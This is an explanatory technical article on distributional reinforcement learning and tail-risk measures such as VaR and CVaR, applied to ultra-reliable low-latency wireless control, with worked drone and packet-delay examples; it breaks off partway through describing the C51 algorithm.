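# Distributional reinforcement learning and tail-risk objectives for mission-critical systems

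## Average outcomes and the full distribution of outcomes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Most of its algorithms judge an action by its average outcome. Distributional reinforcement learning methods estimate the probabilities of all the outcomes, so the agent can also take account of the rare bad ones. A tail-risk objective is a rule for choosing actions based on those rare bad outcomes. These objectives matter most in mission-critical systems such as remote surgery, factory automation and drone control, where an agent that performs very well on average can still fail in a way that its operators cannot accept.

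### Rewards, returns and the Bellman equation

At each step, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that serves as an airborne base station. The drone's state includes its position, its battery level, the density of users below and the delay they experience. Its actions are to fly in one of six directions, hover, recharge, or follow a suggestion from the network's central controller. The reward adds points for quality of service and subtracts them for energy use, broken service guarantees and collisions.

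A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The standard model of an agent interacting with its environment is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The same action in the same state can end well or badly, because interference or a burst of traffic can spoil a manoeuvre that worked a minute earlier.

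What the agent cares about is the return, the sum of the rewards it collects from some point on, with later rewards usually discounted:

$$Z^\pi(s,a) = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

An agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π afterwards. Its return is the sum of the rewards it receives, with a reward t steps later multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about 35% of an immediate one. The return is random because the rewards are random. Its average is the expected value, or Q-value, Q^π(s,a). In most reinforcement learning, the agent estimates this number for each action and takes the action with the highest estimate.

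The agent doesn't have to wait for the whole sum to play out. A return splits into the first reward and the discounted return from the next step, and the averages split the same way. This is the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma\, Q^\pi(S',A')\right]$$

S′ and A′ are the next state and action, and 𝔼 denotes an average over everything random. The agent can use the equation to update its estimate after a single step. If it receives a reward of 2 and currently values the next state and action at 10, then with γ = 0.9 it should move its old estimate towards 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. For the best possible policy, the same equation holds with the best next action in place of A′.

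Judging a policy by its average outcome is an old convention. In the MIT lecture *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare (2023) quotes Richard Bellman's 1957 remark that people almost unanimously accept "some average of the possible outcomes" as the measure of a policy. The lecture contrasts this with a 1980 experiment on foraging birds, in which well-fed birds preferred a fixed amount of food to a fifty-fifty gamble, while hungry birds preferred the gamble. An average cannot account for these preferences because they depend on the spread of outcomes.

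### Quantiles, value at risk and CVaR

The return distribution of an action, which many papers call the value distribution, gives the probabilities of the returns that may follow the action. The tail of a distribution is its rare, bad end, which is the lower end for returns and the upper end for delays. The formulas below are for returns.

A quantile is the value below which a stated fraction of outcomes falls. For a fraction τ, the exact definition is

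$$F_Z^{-1}(\tau) = \inf\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge \tau\}$$

or in words, the smallest value z such that the return has at least probability τ of being z or less. The 0.5-quantile is the median. Finance has its own name for a quantile in the bad tail, value at risk (VaR), and reinforcement learning has borrowed it: the VaR of a return at level τ is simply its τ-quantile.

VaR marks where the tail begins and ignores how far it extends. If the worst tenth of returns all become a hundred times worse, the 0.1-quantile need not move at all. It has other defects, which Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, list for investment portfolios. The VaR of two portfolios held together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs, as if diversification had created risk. VaR is also awkward to optimise, since it can have many local optima. Their preferred measure is conditional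 value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst stated fraction of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(Z) = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau F_Z^{-1}(u)\,du$$

The integral averages the quantiles at all levels from 0 to τ. As τ approaches 1, CVaR becomes the ordinary mean, and as τ approaches 0, it becomes increasingly risk-averse. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) uses the fact that CVaR is never higher than VaR at the same level. If a designer keeps a policy's CVaR at 5% at or above zero, the probability of failure, meaning a return below zero, is therefore at most 5%.

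Rockafellar and Uryasev also found a way to calculate CVaR without first finding the quantile. Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, a paper on reliable routing, gives the version for returns:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(Z) = \max_b \left( b - \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(b-Z)^+\right] \right)$$

The term (b − Z)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return misses a target b, or zero if the return reaches it. The formula is useful because the expected shortfall is an ordinary average, which an agent can estimate from samples. The best b turns out to be the VaR. (Over a long sequence of decisions the target has to change with the rewards already collected, which makes CVaR harder to optimise than the mean.)

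Notation in this literature is inconsistent and easy to misread. Rockafellar and Uryasev use β for the confidence level, so β = 0.95 refers to the worst 5% of losses, whereas τ here is the worst fraction itself. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the corresponding definition for costs as the average of the costs at or above the (1 − α)-quantile, which makes α the worst fraction, but two formulas later it uses α for the confidence level. With α = 0.1, the first usage averages the worst tenth of outcomes and the second averages the worst nine tenths.

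### Hover or move

Bista's drone shows how much can depend on the measure. Suppose that it can hover where it is, or move towards a cluster of users who need ultra-reliable low-latency communication (URLLC), the class of wireless service meant for critical control. Eight simulated episodes of each action give these illustrative returns:

- Hovering: 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12
- Moving: −10, 6, 8, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20

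Moving often earns a high service reward, but it occasionally leads to interference, a drained battery or a missed latency limit. The −10 represents an episode in which one of these happens.

| Measure | Hovering | Moving | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.0 | 10.5 | Moving |
| Median | 10 | 12 | Moving |
| 0.25-quantile (VaR) | 9 | 6 | Hovering |
| Average of the worst quarter (CVaR) | 8.5 | −2 | Hovering |
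| Worst return | 8 | −10 | Hovering |

A standard agent compares mean returns, so it moves. An agent that maximises CVaR at 25% compares the average of the worst quarter of returns, which here means the lowest two of eight. That average is 8.5 for hovering (8 and 9) and −2 for moving (−10 and 6), so this agent hovers. The shortfall formula gives the same values. With a target of 9, hovering falls short by 1 in one episode out of eight, which gives 9 − 4 × 1/8 = 8.5. With a target of 6, moving falls short by 16 in one episode out of eight, which gives 6 − 4 × 16/8 = −2.

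Hovering has the higher CVaR for every fraction below 15/16, not only for one quarter, so moving has the higher CVaR only when the average covers nearly the whole distribution. The difference between VaR and CVaR is clearer when the failure is worse. If the −10 becomes −100, moving's VaR (its 0.25-quantile) stays at 6, while its CVaR drops from −2 to −47.

In this example, a designer could also get the agent to hover by keeping the mean objective and making the penalty for failure larger. Once the bad episode returns less than −14, the mean return of moving falls below 10 and a standard agent hovers too. But the right penalty depends on how often the failure happens and on the return of the good episodes, and the designer may know neither in advance. If the failure were ten times rarer, the penalty would have to be far larger to have the same effect. A tail objective lets the designer state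 the aversion to bad outcomes directly, but it requires estimating the tail.

Penalising variance is another old approach, but a cruder one, because it penalises unusually good returns as well as bad ones. The variance is 1.5 for hovering and about 80 for moving, so even a small penalty favours hovering. Moving's return of 20 adds more to its variance than its return of 6 does, because 20 is further from the mean.

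Farhi prefers another objective, the probability that the return reaches a required threshold. If the operator needs a return of at least 7, hovering succeeds every time and moving succeeds in six episodes out of eight. If the operator needs at least 12, hovering succeeds in one episode out of eight and moving in five. None of these objectives is correct for every system. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) puts them into one framework, in which the designer picks a function that scores each return distribution and the agent looks for the policy with the highest score. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which the score is the mean.

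### Randomness in the world and ignorance about it

With another thousand simulated episodes, the drone could estimate much more precisely how often moving ends in disaster, but moving would still sometimes end in disaster. The imprecision in the estimate is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data and shrinks as data is added. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the process itself, which would remain even with infinite data. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) attributes aleatoric uncertainty in reinforcement learning to random rewards, random changes of state and the randomness of the agent's own policy.

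A return distribution is meant to describe only the randomness in returns. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) stress in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* that their distribution does not measure uncertainty about the environment. The two are easy to confuse because both look like a spread of possible values. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that an agent can make arbitrarily bad decisions if it explores by treating its return distribution as a measure of what it doesn't know.

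Suppose one action always gives a return of 1, and another gives 0 or 1.8 with equal probability, for an average of 0.9. Thompson sampling, a common exploration method, draws a plausible average return for each action from the agent's beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. After a million trials, the beliefs are narrow and the agent almost always takes the first action. If it mistakenly draws from the return distributions instead, it will keep taking the second action about half the time, however much data it collects. The opposite mistake, measuring risk by uncertainty about the average, is dangerous for a cautious controller. That uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, so the agent may end up treating a risky action as safe because it has tried it many times.

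An agent can track both its own ignorance and the randomness of outcomes by using several distributional learners that estimate the same quantiles. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes this method, which Clements and colleagues formalised in 2020. It splits the variance of all the estimates into two parts. The variance between learners at each quantile, averaged over the quantiles, measures ignorance, and the variance of the learners' averaged distribution measures randomness. For example, if one learner puts two quantiles at 4 and 8 and another puts them at 6 and 10, their estimates have a variance of 1 at each quantile. The averaged distribution has quantiles at 5 and 9, with a variance of 4, so the total variance is 5.

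A single learned distribution does not provide this check. It is estimated from limited data, and its shape does not show whether the agent has seen ten failures or none. If the drone's simulator had happened to produce only the seven good episodes of moving, the agent would have learned a distribution that did not include the disaster.

### Where the approach came from

The study of return distributions is almost as old as the Bellman equation. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos trace it to work by Jaquette in 1973 and Sobel in 1982. For decades, though, reinforcement learning researchers used these distributions for special purposes, such as building risk-sensitive algorithms, modelling uncertainty about parameters or proving theorems. Even safety researchers paid them little attention. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) points out that a comprehensive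 2015 review of safe reinforcement learning barely mentioned the idea.

*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) made the distribution central. It trained a neural network to play Atari video games using a distributional version of the Bellman equation, which replaces averages with whole distributions, and achieved the best scores then known on a number of games. Its main argument was that learning a full distribution makes neural network training more stable, not that it helps manage risk. The agent still chose the action with the highest mean, so it would have moved if given Bista's two actions. Later researchers trained networks to predict arbitrary quantiles of the return and used those to choose actions by risk. The field's first comprehensive textbook, Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland's *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023), covers applications ranging from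 finance to robotics and neuroscience.

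## Why rare long delays matter more than average delay

In a network that carries control commands, the rare bad outcome is usually a message that arrives too late. A drone or robot arm receives commands in packets, small units of data that each take a slightly different time to arrive. These differences hardly matter if a command arrives within its time limit, but a late command may be as useless as one that never arrives.

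### Delay, deadlines and reliability

A packet's end-to-end delay is the time from when the sending application hands it over to when the receiving application gets it. According to She, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Tutorial on Ultra-Reliable and Low-Latency Communications in 6G*, radio transmission accounts for only a small part of this delay, and the bigger obstacle is the random delay from queueing, waiting for channel access, and processing. Over long distances, the signal's travel time alone can exceed the whole delay budget.

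The deadline is the longest delay the application can accept. The delay violation probability is the probability that the delay D exceeds the deadline d. Taleb Zadeh Kasgari, Saad and colleagues (2019), in *Experienced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, impose a limit on it for each user of a network, which in simpler notation is

$$P(D > d) < 1 - \rho$$

The required reliability, ρ, is the probability that a packet arrives in time. If ρ is 99.999%, at most one packet in 100,000 may be late. A lost packet has an infinite delay, so ρ covers both lost and late packets.

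Engineers also use "reliability" in an older sense, to mean the probability that a system works without a failure throughout a period. Reliability theory distinguishes this from availability, the probability that the system is working at a given moment, as López, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) explain in *Statistical Tools and Methodologies for Ultrareliable Low-Latency Communication*. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a controller sends 1,000 packets a second and each independently has a one in 100,000 chance of being late. Any single packet is almost certain to be on time, but the chance of a full minute without a late packet is only about 55%.

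### The official targets

The main targets come from 3GPP, the partnership that writes the technical specifications for mobile networks. The October 2025 version of its 5G radio requirements (ETSI, 2025) has two separate delay targets for URLLC. The first is an average delay of 0.5 ms in each direction, with no high reliability requirement attached. The second is that a 32-byte packet should arrive within 1 ms with probability 99.999%. For communication between vehicles, the probability is the same, but the packets are 300 bytes and the time limit is between 3 and 10 ms.

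These limits cover only the radio link, from when a packet enters the radio protocol layers until it leaves them. She and colleagues interpret the 5G requirement more strictly, as 1 ms from end to end with a loss probability between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷. A radio link can meet the 3GPP target while the complete service misses the end-to-end one. Factory applications often allow more time. In ETSI's *Service requirements for cyber-physical control applications in vertical domains* (2024), another 3GPP specification, low latency in factory automation typically means delivery in under 10 ms.

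The targets for 6G may be tighter. ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, has set research goals, not requirements, of 0.1 to 1 ms for latency and 99.999% to 99.99999% for reliability. According to ITU's *IMT-2030* (2026), an expert group agreed draft requirements in February 2026 and sent them to a study group that was due to consider them on 1 December. ITU kept the draft confidential in the meantime. In 6G, hyper-reliable and low-latency communication succeeds URLLC. Lee, in *Building the Foundation for Global 6G Standardization*, lists a factory hall as its test environment and expects the final specifications by June 2030.

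### What a late command does

Many machines run under closed-loop control, in which a sensor measures what the machine is doing and a controller uses the measurement to send a correction. A late correction applies to a situation that has already changed. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 0.3 metres in 10 ms and 1.5 metres in 50 ms.

In remote surgery, touch sensors produce at least 1,000 packets a second, so the gap between packets is at most 1 ms. She et al. point out that when delays vary by more than this gap, commands can arrive in the wrong order and make the control system unstable. If one command takes 2.5 ms and the next, sent 1 ms later, takes only 1 ms, the newer command arrives first and the older one then overrides it. Numbering the commands lets the receiver discard the older one, but that command is then lost.

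Vehicles that share safety messages can learn of hazards in their own sensors' blind areas, but only if the messages are recent. In factories, a late acknowledgement can trigger a failure response even when the original alarm arrived on time. ETSI's specification for control applications describes alarms that the receiver must acknowledge within a set time. If no acknowledgement arrives by then, the sender repeats the alarm or starts a failure response.

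Most machines can tolerate one missed command because they keep following the previous one until the next arrives and corrects any error. 3GPP uses the term survival time for how long an application can continue without an expected message. Consecutive misses are worse than scattered ones because the error has time to grow. Suppose a balancing robot's tilt grows by 30% with every command it misses, and each command that arrives restores the original tilt. Ten consecutive misses increase the tilt almost fourteenfold, while ten scattered misses never increase it by more than 30%.

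The delay violation probability doesn't distinguish between these cases. The controller sends 1,000 commands a second, and one in 100,000 is late. If the late commands are independent, three in a row occur about once in 30,000 years. If each late command has a 50% chance of being followed by another, a run of three or more occurs about every 13 minutes, even though the fraction of late commands is the same.

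Wireless delays tend to cluster. A long queue holds up every packet in it, and a weak signal can outlast several attempts to send. Yu and Yang (2025), in *Adaptive Cooperative Transmission Design for Ultra-Reliable Low-Latency Communications via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the channel stays constant throughout a packet's time budget, because URLLC budgets are usually shorter than the time a channel takes to change. Under that assumption, if the signal is weak on the first attempt, it is still weak when the packet is retransmitted.

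López and colleagues show that a radio link needs much less power if its designer counts only the interruptions that last long enough to do harm. In their example, the link's error correction can bridge a 0.2 ms fade, a period when the signal is too weak to decode. They calculate how far the average signal must exceed the minimum for decoding to keep the failure probability at 10⁻⁷. The required margin is 70 decibels if every fade counts as a failure and 55.5 decibels if only fades longer than 0.2 ms count, a reduction in power of about 28 times. These fades are much shorter than a gap in a robot's commands, but the same reasoning applies to survival times.

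### A queue and a system with rare stalls

A simple queue shows how the average delay and the violation probability can disagree. In an M/M/1 queue, packets arrive at random times at an average rate λ and a single server handles them one at a time, at an average rate μ when it is busy. The two Ms stand for "memoryless": the gaps between arrivals and the service times both have exponential distributions. When λ is less than μ, the total time a packet spends waiting and in service is also exponential:

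$$P(D > d) = e^{-(\mu-\lambda)d}$$

The mean delay is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the average rate at which the server can handle packets and λ is the average rate at which they arrive. If μ is two packets per millisecond and λ is one, the mean delay is 1 ms, and the chance that a packet takes longer than 10 ms is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045.

A second system might deliver 99.9% of packets in exactly 0.9 ms but stall on the other 0.1%, which take 50.9 ms. Its mean delay is 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 50.9 = 0.95 ms, which is lower than the queue's. But it misses a 10 ms deadline with probability 0.001, 22 times as often as the queue does.

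| Measure | Queue | System with stalls | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean delay | 1.00 ms | 0.95 ms | Stalls |
| 0.99-quantile | 4.6 ms | 0.9 ms | Stalls |
| 0.999-quantile | 6.9 ms | 0.9 ms | Stalls |
| 0.9999-quantile | 9.2 ms | 50.9 ms | Queue |
| Average of the slowest 0.1% (CVaR) | 7.9 ms | 50.9 ms | Queue |
| Probability of exceeding 10 ms | 0.000045 | 0.001 | Queue |

Even the 0.999-quantile of delay is lower for the system with stalls, because the stalls begin just beyond it. At 1,000 packets a second, that system misses a deadline about once a second on average, and the queue about once every 22 seconds. Neither would meet a requirement that 99.999% of packets arrive within 10 ms. The queue would need a mean delay below 0.87 ms to do so.

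The probability of a long delay is also far more sensitive to load than the mean delay is. If traffic in the queue rises by 20%, from 1 to 1.2 packets per millisecond, the mean delay rises by 25%, from 1 to 1.25 ms, while the probability of a delay over 10 ms rises more than sevenfold, from e⁻¹⁰ to e⁻⁸. An operator who monitors only the mean would see a modest slowdown and miss the much larger increase in long delays.

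### Estimating the tail of a delay

Engineers had tools for delay tails long before they applied reinforcement learning to networks. The simplest assumes that the tail is roughly exponential:

$$P(D > d) \approx c\,e^{-\theta d}$$

The decay rate θ measures how quickly long delays become rarer, and c is a constant. In the first queue above, θ is 1 per millisecond, so every 2.3 ms added to the deadline makes a violation ten times less likely. Many other queues have approximately exponential tails if their traffic and service times do not vary too wildly. A designer can then turn a deadline and a violation probability into a required decay rate. The effective capacity of a channel is the highest constant rate of traffic it can carry while achieving that decay rate.

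When the distribution is unknown, an inequality can still put a ceiling on the tail. Markov's inequality needs only the mean: the probability that a delay exceeds d is at most the mean divided by d. For the queue, this gives at most 10% at 10 ms, which is correct but over 2,000 times too high. Chernoff's bound uses the average of e^(θD), in which long delays count much more heavily, and picks the θ that gives the lowest ceiling:

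$$P(D > d) \le \min_{\theta \ge 0}\; e^{-\theta d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta D}\right]$$

This gives 0.0012 for the queue, about 27 times the true probability. The tighter bound is harder to estimate from data, because a few very long delays dominate the average. López and colleagues warn that a bound can fail if the designer replaces the true average with one from a small sample.

Extreme value theory is a way to extrapolate from moderately long delays to very long ones. It doesn't require the whole distribution to have a known shape. For a broad class of distributions, the amount by which a delay exceeds a sufficiently high threshold u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

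$$P(D > u + y \mid D > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\kappa y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\kappa}$$

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess y. If the shape κ is positive, the tail is heavy and very long delays remain relatively likely. As κ approaches 0, the tail becomes exponential. If κ is negative, the delay has a maximum. To estimate the probability of exceeding 10 ms, the engineer picks a lower threshold, such as 3 ms, and fits σ and κ to the excesses above it. The engineer then multiplies the fraction of packets that exceed 3 ms by the fitted probability that the excess is greater than 7 ms. For the queue, about 5% of packets exceed 3 ms and the excess has σ = 1 ms and κ = 0, so the result is 0.05 × e⁻⁷, or about 0.000045 again.

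The estimated probability depends heavily on κ. If an engineer with the same data estimated κ as 0.2, the probability would be 14 times too high. At −0.1, it would be about 150 times too low, and the model would imply that no delay could exceed 13 ms. A threshold that is too low may invalidate the approximation, while one that is too high leaves few packets to fit. López and colleagues note that the theory usually still works for data that are correlated over time, as network delays are.

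Extrapolation is reasonable when the longest delays have the same causes as the moderately long ones. The stalls in the second system have a different cause, since no packet there takes between 0.9 and 50.9 ms. About 37% of samples of 1,000 packets would contain no stall, and a curve fitted to such a sample could not reveal one. Checking directly requires many more packets, which She et al. estimate at 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ for URLLC loss rates.

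### One packet's delay and the return of an episode

A distributional agent learns the tail of the return, which may differ from the tail of the packet delay. The two match if the return consists of a single packet's delay, for example when each episode ends with the delivery of one packet and the reward is minus its delay. If the agent collects such a reward for every packet in a long episode, its return is minus the total delay, which can hide individual late packets.

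Consider three undiscounted episodes of 1,000 packets each, with a deadline of 10 ms:

- Every packet takes 0.95 ms. The total is 950 ms and no packet is late.
- One packet takes 50.9 ms and the others take 0.9 ms. The total is again 950 ms, but one packet is late.
- Every packet takes 1.1 ms. The total is 1,100 ms and no packet is late.

The first two episodes have the same return. The third has the worst return, although it missed no deadline. An agent that maximised the CVaR of this return would try to avoid episodes that are slow overall, and it might accept occasional stalls in exchange. Better estimates of the return distribution would not fix this, because the reward penalises overall delay rather than missed deadlines.

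Discounting can also hide late packets. With γ = 0.9, a 50 ms stall 100 packets from now lowers the return by about as much as an extra 0.0013 ms on the current packet.

The designer can fix this by changing what the return measures, either by treating each packet as its own episode or by penalising each missed deadline separately. If the machine can survive two misses in a row, the designer can penalise only the third, but the state must then include the current number of consecutive misses. Otherwise the agent can't predict whether the next miss will be penalised.

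### Lateness as a yes-or-no cost

If the aim is to meet one deadline, the agent doesn't need a distribution at all. Let the cost of a packet be 1 if it is late and 0 if it is on time. The average of this cost is the violation probability:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{D > d\}\right] = P(D > d)$$

The symbol 𝟏{D > d} equals 1 when the delay exceeds the deadline and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the violation probability, so an ordinary agent that learns expected values can minimise that probability directly. With a 10 ms deadline, the agent would choose the queue in the table, whose average is 0.000045, over the other system, whose average is 0.001. This is Farhi's threshold objective with a packet's delay in place of the return.

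López and colleagues report that an earlier review of URLLC called for moving from expected utility and average quantities to methods that deal with risk and tails. This is a good argument against using average delay, but not against expected values in general, because the violation probability is itself an expected value.

In Yu and Yang's simulation, a source has 2 ms to send a 32-byte packet to a destination through a relay. The source and the relay are separate agents, each with a deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates expected values). For each attempt, an agent picks one of 300 combinations of signal spacing, slot length and coding. The relay receives a reward of 1 for delivering the packet, −1 if time runs out and −0.1 for each failed attempt that leaves some time. The source receives less than 1 for reaching the relay if it leaves too little time for the second leg.

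Each agent's state includes the time remaining. The expected-value calculation would not work without it, because the same attempt can be safe with 1.5 ms left and hopeless with 0.1 ms left. The trained agents lost nearly as few packets as a scheme that knew the state of both radio links in advance, which Yu and Yang use as a lower limit on loss. This result comes only from simulation. The agents never learn a distribution, although their expected values are not exact violation probabilities because of the extra penalties and a discount factor of 0.95.

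Rare failures are still hard to observe with a yes-or-no cost, and a distributional agent would have the same problem. At a violation probability of 10⁻⁵, the cost is 0 for all but about one packet in 100,000, and Yu and Yang trained on only 100,000 episodes. Agents see more failures early in training, when their choices are still poor.

### What the whole distribution adds

An agent that learns each system's full delay distribution can choose the better system for any deadline. With a 3 ms deadline, the strictest in the 3GPP range for vehicles, the queue is late 5% of the time and the system with stalls only 0.1%. The system with stalls is late less often for any deadline from 0.9 to 6.9 ms, and the queue is late less often from there until 50.9 ms. An agent that had learned only the probability of missing a 10 ms deadline could not make the right choice for an application that needs 3 ms.

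The distribution also shows how late the late packets are. Packets that miss the 10 ms deadline are late by an average of 1 ms in the queue and 40.9 ms in the other system. A yes-or-no penalty for missing the deadline treats these delays the same. For a robot with a survival time of 5 ms beyond the deadline, a late packet is usually harmless in the queue but not in the other system.

An expected-value agent can get some of this information by learning several averages together, such as how often packets miss each of ten deadlines and how late they are on average. As the number of deadlines grows, these averages amount to an estimate of the delay distribution. A distributional agent is most useful in practice when the designer doesn't know in advance which deadlines or penalties will matter.

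A learned distribution also lets an operator change the risk level without retraining. To switch from the worst 10% of outcomes to the worst 1%, the agent averages a smaller part of each action's distribution. This method is exact when the agent makes a single decision. In a longer sequence, the distribution still reflects later decisions made at the old risk level. To make the whole sequence more cautious, the operator must retrain the agent or use one that was trained to act at many risk levels.

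## How an algorithm learns a whole return distribution

An agent could learn a return distribution by recording complete returns and counting how often each occurs, but that would take many full episodes for every state and action. It is usually much faster to build each estimate from the current estimates for the next step, as an ordinary agent does.

### The distributional Bellman equation

The ordinary Bellman equation relates averages. Without the averages, it becomes the distributional Bellman equation:

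$$Z^\pi(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R + \gamma\, Z^\pi(S',A')$$

The D above the equals sign means the two sides have the same distribution, though they need not be equal in any one episode. To compute the right-hand side, the agent takes the return distribution of each possible next state and action, multiplies its returns by γ and adds the reward. It then mixes the resulting distributions, weighting each by its probability.

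Suppose a packet crosses two hops, from a source to a relay and from the relay to its destination. Each hop takes 1 ms with probability 0.9 or 5 ms with probability 0.1. The undiscounted return is minus the total delay, but the example is easier to follow in delays. At the relay, the remaining delay is that of a single hop. At the source, the equation adds the first hop's delay to it, which gives three possible totals:

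- Both hops are fast: 2 ms, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
- One hop is fast and the other slow: 6 ms, with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.
- Both hops are slow: 10 ms, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The ordinary equation gives only the mean, 1.4 + 1.4 = 2.8 ms. If the deadline is 8 ms, one packet in 100 is late, but a path that took exactly 2.8 ms every time would have the same mean.

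A learning agent doesn't know these probabilities, so it has to work from samples. If it sees a packet take 5 ms on the first hop, it adds 5 ms to each time in its current distribution for the relay. This gives a target of 6 ms with probability 0.9 and 10 ms with probability 0.1. The agent then mixes a little of this target into its estimate for the source, for example 5% target and 95% old estimate. About nine targets in ten come from fast first hops and the rest from slow ones, so over many packets the estimate settles close to probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

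The agent can learn about the 10 ms outcome this way without ever seeing a packet that was slow on both hops. This helps when failures are combinations of rare events, but it depends on the assumption by Bellemare and colleagues that the reward, the next state and the return that follows are independent sources of randomness. Suppose congestion always slows both hops together, so that 10% of packets take 10 ms and the rest take 2 ms. The mean is still 2.8 ms, and an ordinary agent still estimates it correctly. But a distributional agent whose state at the relay contains no information about the congestion would still learn a 1% chance of a 10 ms delay, when the true chance is 10%. Wireless delays tend to cluster, so a designer may have to include more information in the state to estimate the tail accurately than to estimate the mean.

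### Convergence for a fixed policy

The agent's initial estimates are arbitrary, and it updates them using other estimates that may also be wrong. To show that this process converges, Bellemare and colleagues measure error by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. For returns or delays, it is the average gap between the two distributions' quantiles:

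$$W(U,V) = \int_0^1 \left|F_U^{-1}(u) - F_V^{-1}(u)\right| du$$

For example, a prediction of exactly 2.8 ms is about 1.3 ms away from the two-hop distribution. That is the average distance the probability has to move to turn one into the other: 81% of it moves 0.8 ms, 18% moves 3.2 ms and 1% moves 7.2 ms.

Now take any two sets of estimates and update both with the distributional Bellman equation. Adding the same reward to two distributions shifts them equally, so the distance between them stays the same. Multiplying the returns by γ multiplies the distance by γ. Mixing over next states cannot leave the results further apart than the worst pair that went into the mixture. Together, these facts give

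$$\max_{s,a} W(\mathcal{T}Z_1, \mathcal{T}Z_2) \le \gamma\, \max_{s,a} W(Z_1, Z_2)$$

where 𝒯 is one update of every state and action under a fixed policy. The true distributions do not change when updated, so if Z₂ is the truth, each update reduces the largest error in Z₁ by at least a factor of γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 updates reduce it to less than 1% of its initial size. The two-hop example has no discounting, but it ends after two steps, so two updates make it exact.

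The proof depends on how one measures error. If the true return is always 0, an agent might start by guessing that it is always 10. With γ = 0.9 and no reward, successive updates change the guess to 9, 8.1 and so on. Each update shrinks the Wasserstein distance between the guess and the true return by 10%. Total variation, which compares the probabilities of each outcome and ignores how far apart the outcomes are, stays at its maximum because the guess never equals the true value. Bellemare and colleagues point out that the update does not reliably shrink Kullback–Leibler divergence either, although their own algorithm uses it for training.

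A small Wasserstein distance is also weak evidence that the estimated tail is accurate. An estimate that recorded every 10 ms delay as 6 ms would be only 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 ms from the true distribution, yet it would contain no late packets.

### When the policy changes

An agent that is improving its policy updates each estimated return distribution using the next action with the highest mean return. The means still converge to those of the best policy, but the distributions may not.

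Bellemare and colleagues show this with a two-state example. The agent always moves from the first state to the second, where it chooses between a safe action that returns 0 and a risky action that returns 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability. The risky action is better because its mean return is 0.01. The agent's estimates are all correct except that it puts the risky returns at 0.99 and −1.01, an error of 0.02. It therefore chooses the safe action, and its next update gives the first state a return of 0. The Wasserstein distance between this estimate and the true return distribution is 1, fifty times the largest error before the update, although the estimated mean is off by only 0.01.

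In this case later updates correct the mistake. If the two actions have exactly the same mean, though, some tie-breaking rules make the distribution alternate forever. The estimates converge when there is only one best policy, but may keep switching between distributions when there are several. In a network with two routes, one that always takes 2.8 ms and one with the two hops above, the estimated probability of missing an 8 ms deadline could keep switching between 0 and 1%. This doesn't hurt an agent that cares only about the mean, but it makes the tail estimate unreliable for an operator. *ES-C51* (2025) addresses the switching with Expected Sarsa, which averages over the next actions according to the policy's probabilities instead of using only the action with the highest mean.

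Choosing the highest mean also introduces overestimation, because the highest of several noisy estimates is more likely than the others to be too high. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) points out that in distributional learning, this bias affects whole regions of the predicted distribution. An estimate can be too high because it omits a rare disaster. Without its one bad episode, the drone's risky move would appear to return 13.4 on average instead of 10.5, and the agent would be more likely to choose it. *D2 Actor Critic* trains two networks and uses the entire distribution from whichever has the lower mean. This makes the estimates more cautious on average, but the distribution with the lower mean doesn't necessarily have the more accurate tail.

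### C51: fixed returns and learned probabilities

Exact distributions quickly become too large to store. If ten hops each have two possible delays, there can be 1,024 different totals. Practical algorithms therefore approximate each distribution with a fixed number of values.

C51, the algorithm that Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses 51 fixed returns and learns the probability of each. For Atari games, they spaced the returns evenly from −10 to 10, so neighbouring values are 0.4 apart. The network takes in the game screen and outputs 51 probabilities for every action. After each step of play, with reward r, the algorithm does the following:

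1. It calculates the mean return of each action in the next state and selects the action with the highest.
2. It multiplies each of the 51 returns by γ and adds r. Any result outside the range moves to the nearest end.
3. It splits the probability of each result between the two nearest fixed returns, with more going to the nearer one. This is the projection step.
4. It adjusts the network so that its prediction moves towards the projected target.

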